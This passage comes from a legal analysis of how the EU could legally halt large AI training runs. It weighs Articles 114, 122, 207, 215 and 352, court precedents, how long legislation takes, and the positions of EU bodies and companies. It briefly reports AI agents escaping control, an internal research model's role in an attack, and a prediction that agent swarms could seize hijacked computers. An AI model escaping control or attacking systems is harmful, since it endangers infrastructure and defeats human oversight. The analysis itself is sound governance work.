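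The safety motive would not by itself make the law invalid. The Court accepted in the same judgment that protecting public health can be a decisive factor in a law based on this article, provided the law actually improves the market. The developer's stronger argument is that there have been no national halts.

*Vodafone* (C-58/08), from 2010, partly helps the EU. The Court upheld EU caps on the price of roaming (using a mobile phone in another member state), which several operators had argued Article 114 couldn't support. Prices were high and governments were under pressure to address them, but a national regulator couldn't control what foreign operators charged its own country's operators. Separate national measures were therefore likely, and the EU could act before they appeared. The Court also noted that the limit on retail prices was temporary.

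The Commission could make a similar argument about training. Data-centre operators rent out processors across borders, and a national halt has no force in other countries. If Germany stopped dangerous runs and Finland didn't, developers would choose Finnish data centres, which would distort competition between operators. But the Commission would need evidence that governments were considering halts, such as draft laws or public demands. It would be sufficient evidence if a German authority stopped a run and the developer resumed it in Finland a week later.

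The 2014 short-selling judgment (C-270/12) is the closest precedent for the halt order itself. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. After the financial crisis, the EU let its securities agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), ban such trades in an emergency. The United Kingdom challenged the power. The Court's Advocate General agreed that Article 114 was the wrong basis, because an agency that overrides national authorities isn't harmonising their laws, and suggested Article 352 instead.

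The Court disagreed and upheld the power. Member states had reacted to the crisis with different bans, and the EU could give one body the expertise and authority to respond quickly and consistently. It could also let that body address decisions to individual companies.

The limits on ESMA's power mattered a great deal. It could act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months, or the ban would lapse. The courts could check whether it had met these conditions. The draft above copies the three-month limit, but it would have a better chance in court if it also required a cross-border threat and let national authorities act first.

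The two cases still differ, because ESMA banned trades to keep an existing market working, while a halt would stop work on something that isn't yet for sale. The legislators could reduce this difference by guaranteeing developers in return that a run meeting the EU's safety conditions could go ahead in any member state, and that no national authority could stop it for reasons the EU had already assessed. The law would then remove barriers as well as create one, which the tobacco directive failed to do.

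Many governments would dislike that bargain, because they would give up some of the police powers they have now. Article 114(10) offers a compromise by providing, where appropriate, for a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional measures for reasons such as public security, subject to EU control. Under such a clause, a government could stop a run quickly and justify its decision to the EU afterwards.

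With these features, Article 114 would probably support a power to halt Runs 1 and 2. It is a less secure basis for halting Run 3, especially if the foreign company owns the data centre and sells neither models nor computing power in the Union.

The law would also have to comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Recital 14 to the Omnibus regulation is a useful model for drafting this part. It justifies the image ban by its narrow scope and the rights of the people it protects. In a recital for a halt power, legislators could similarly explain why the power covers only the largest runs and lasts only as long as the danger.

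### Whether research belongs to the member states

A developer might still object that training is research, and the EU could not base a binding halt on its research powers. Article 4(3) TFEU lets the Union carry out research activities, in particular by setting up programmes, but it must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers over research. France, for example, could still permit a run that the EU had tried to halt on that basis.

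But Article 4(3) limits only the EU's research powers and doesn't protect research from EU laws with another legal basis. The EU used Article 114 for its 2010 directive on animal experiments, under which scientists need an authorisation for each project and can lose it if they break the conditions. Its 2009 directive on laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms is a closer precedent for a power to halt training. If an authority learns that such work is much riskier than it had thought, it can order the laboratory to suspend or end the work, whether or not anyone intended to sell the result.

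The EU adopted the 2009 directive under its environmental powers, which would be a strained legal basis for regulating AI. But the directive shows that the EU can regulate a dangerous experiment before there is a product.

### Emergency measures under Article 122

Article 122(1) is attractive because it is fast. The Council decides by qualified majority, and Parliament has no vote. The Council may adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity between member states, particularly if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products.

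Governments have used the article often since 2020. During the 2022 energy crisis, the Council adopted gas-saving targets 16 days after the Commission proposed them, and later a levy on energy companies' surplus profits. In May 2025 it set up SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons, about ten weeks after the proposal. In December 2025 it used the article to keep the Russian central bank's assets in the EU frozen indefinitely, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

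These uses have caused disputes about who gets to decide. Parliament challenged SAFE in the Court in August 2025, saying that it supported the loans but that the Council had excluded it by choosing the wrong treaty article. Hungary complained that the decision on Russian assets avoided the unanimous vote required to renew sanctions.

The difficulty in justifying a halt is showing an economic emergency. If escaped AI agents had shut down payment systems and hospitals' suppliers in several countries, the Council could plausibly order developers to stop similar runs while engineers restored services, because the halt would protect supplies and help the countries affected. A fear that the next model might escape, before any damage has occurred, is a prediction about safety and involves no present effect on the economy.

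The decision on Russian assets may help a government that wants to act earlier, because the Council justified it partly by the economic harm that releasing the money could cause in future. The Court might not accept such a broad reading, and the risk from an AI model is harder to estimate than the risk from releasing a known sum of money.

If the Council did use Article 122, it would do better to give the Commission a temporary power to halt training runs, lasting six months, than to name one developer in a regulation. The Commission could then act against several runs, and Parliament and the Council could work on a permanent law during those six months.

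### Trade, sanctions and the residual power

The EU could use Article 207, the trade power behind the Dual-Use Regulation, to restrict the renting of very large clusters to foreign customers, which would cover Run 3. It couldn't use Article 207 for Run 1, because the law must relate specifically to international trade, and a European company training in Europe isn't trading with anyone outside. Passing such a law would also be slow. The Commission proposed the present Dual-Use Regulation in September 2016, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in May 2021.

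Sanctions under Article 215 are much quicker. The governments first agree unanimously on a foreign-policy decision, and the Council then adopts the economic measures by qualified majority. In October 2025 the EU used this route to ban providing certain AI and high-performance computing services to Russian customers. If the EU sanctioned the foreign developer in Run 3, the European data centre would probably have to stop serving that developer.

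However, sanctions need a foreign-policy aim. Since 2019 the EU has been able to sanction those responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad, but a company that lost control of an AI agent by accident isn't obviously "responsible" in that sense. Most of the companies that might be sanctioned are American, and a single EU government that wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States could veto the decision.

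Article 352 lets the EU act when action is necessary for one of the treaties' aims and no other article provides the power. The EU could use it if the Court decided that stopping a training run doesn't improve the market. All 27 governments would have to agree, the European Parliament would have to consent, and the German government could vote in favour only after the German parliament had passed a law allowing it to. The EU used the article's predecessor to set up its Fundamental Rights Agency, and that law took about 20 months from proposal to adoption.

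### How long the EU takes to legislate

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force that August. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

The Omnibus was far quicker. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Borg Bugeja, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*, 2026). Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament and the Council had agreed the final text by 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

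The following table shows how far a 290-day training run would get if it started on the day of the proposal.

| Law | Dates | Days | Progress of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposed 21 April 2021, in force 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | Finished 908 days earlier |
| AI Omnibus | Proposed 19 November 2025, in force 27 July 2026 | 250 | 86% |
| EU COVID certificate | Proposed 17 March 2021, applied from 1 July 2021 | 106 | 37% |
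| Gas-saving regulation (Article 122) | Proposed 20 July 2022, in force 9 August 2022 | 20 | 7% |

The Omnibus had advantages that a halt power wouldn't. It amended an existing law, mostly gave companies more time, and had a hard deadline, because the original duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Still, the legislators added the ban on intimate-image systems, which wasn't in the Commission's proposal, and finished on time. They can evidently agree on a new prohibition within months if most of them want it.

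The time it took to pass the COVID certificate law is a rough minimum for a substantial new law that needs Parliament's agreement. In less urgent cases, the Council also has to wait eight weeks so that national parliaments can object that the matter belongs to the member states.

A new law could apply to a run that had already started. EU law generally allows new rules to govern the future effects of an existing situation, so the Commission could stop the rest of the run but couldn't fine the developer for the part already done. The legislators would have to make the power effective as soon as the law entered into force, without the two years of preparation they allowed before enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models.

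According to Constantin, Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come years too late, and one as fast as the Omnibus might only just be in time. He may well be wrong about the date, but the Commission has to decide whether to propose a law without knowing.

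### Who wants new rules

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any member state appears to have proposed a power to stop training. According to Arab48, Virkkunen said in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate more. Uuk summarises the reason as the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries don't follow.

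Parliament has come closest to asking for rules on development. In November it adopted a resolution on AI and European integration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). It also calls for safeguards from the development stage onwards, provided they don't unduly hinder innovation or competitiveness (Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*). Opponents of a power to halt training could cite that condition.

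The resolution isn't binding. Under Article 225 TFEU, a majority of all 720 members of the European Parliament can formally ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. That majority is 361 votes, fewer than the resolution received, though many members who supported its general language might not vote for a ban on training.

Some members are more interested in other reforms. Axel Voss, a German conservative who has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, complains that it has neglected liability for harm caused by AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members who usually support von der Leyen have split over whether to revive liability rules. The threat of damages might make a developer more careful during training, but it wouldn't let an authority stop the run.

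Campaigners have mostly asked for stronger enforcement of existing law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission in July, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The November letter to EU leaders calls for full enforcement and for EU support for an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

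This restraint has a tactical reason. The Omnibus left the systemic-risk duties untouched, as Constantin points out, but if the Commission reopened the Act to add a halt power, governments worried about competitiveness could weaken those duties.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues, as Pistillo does, that the Act may already apply to models that a company uses only internally. She notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the Court agreed with her, legislators would have less to change for internal use, but they would still have to deal with pre-training. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, wants the EU to update the Act as the technology develops, Uuk reports, but he hasn't called for a power to halt training.

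Companies disagree. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act because they feared unclear and overlapping rules would hold them back. They would presumably oppose a halt power even more strongly. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, instead criticised Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack.

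In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI laboratories asked the American government for a way to pace development. Amodei also asked Washington for an exemption from competition law so that rival laboratories could coordinate on safety. EU competition law raises the same problem, because an agreement among competitors to stop training could count as a cartel. If the Commission ordered a halt, that wouldn't be an agreement between companies, so a laboratory that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind its rivals might welcome the order.

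Most governments seem to prefer an international solution. The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. The Trump administration opposes international rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A government whose economy depends on exports to the United States might expect a harsher response if the EU stopped an American company's training run.
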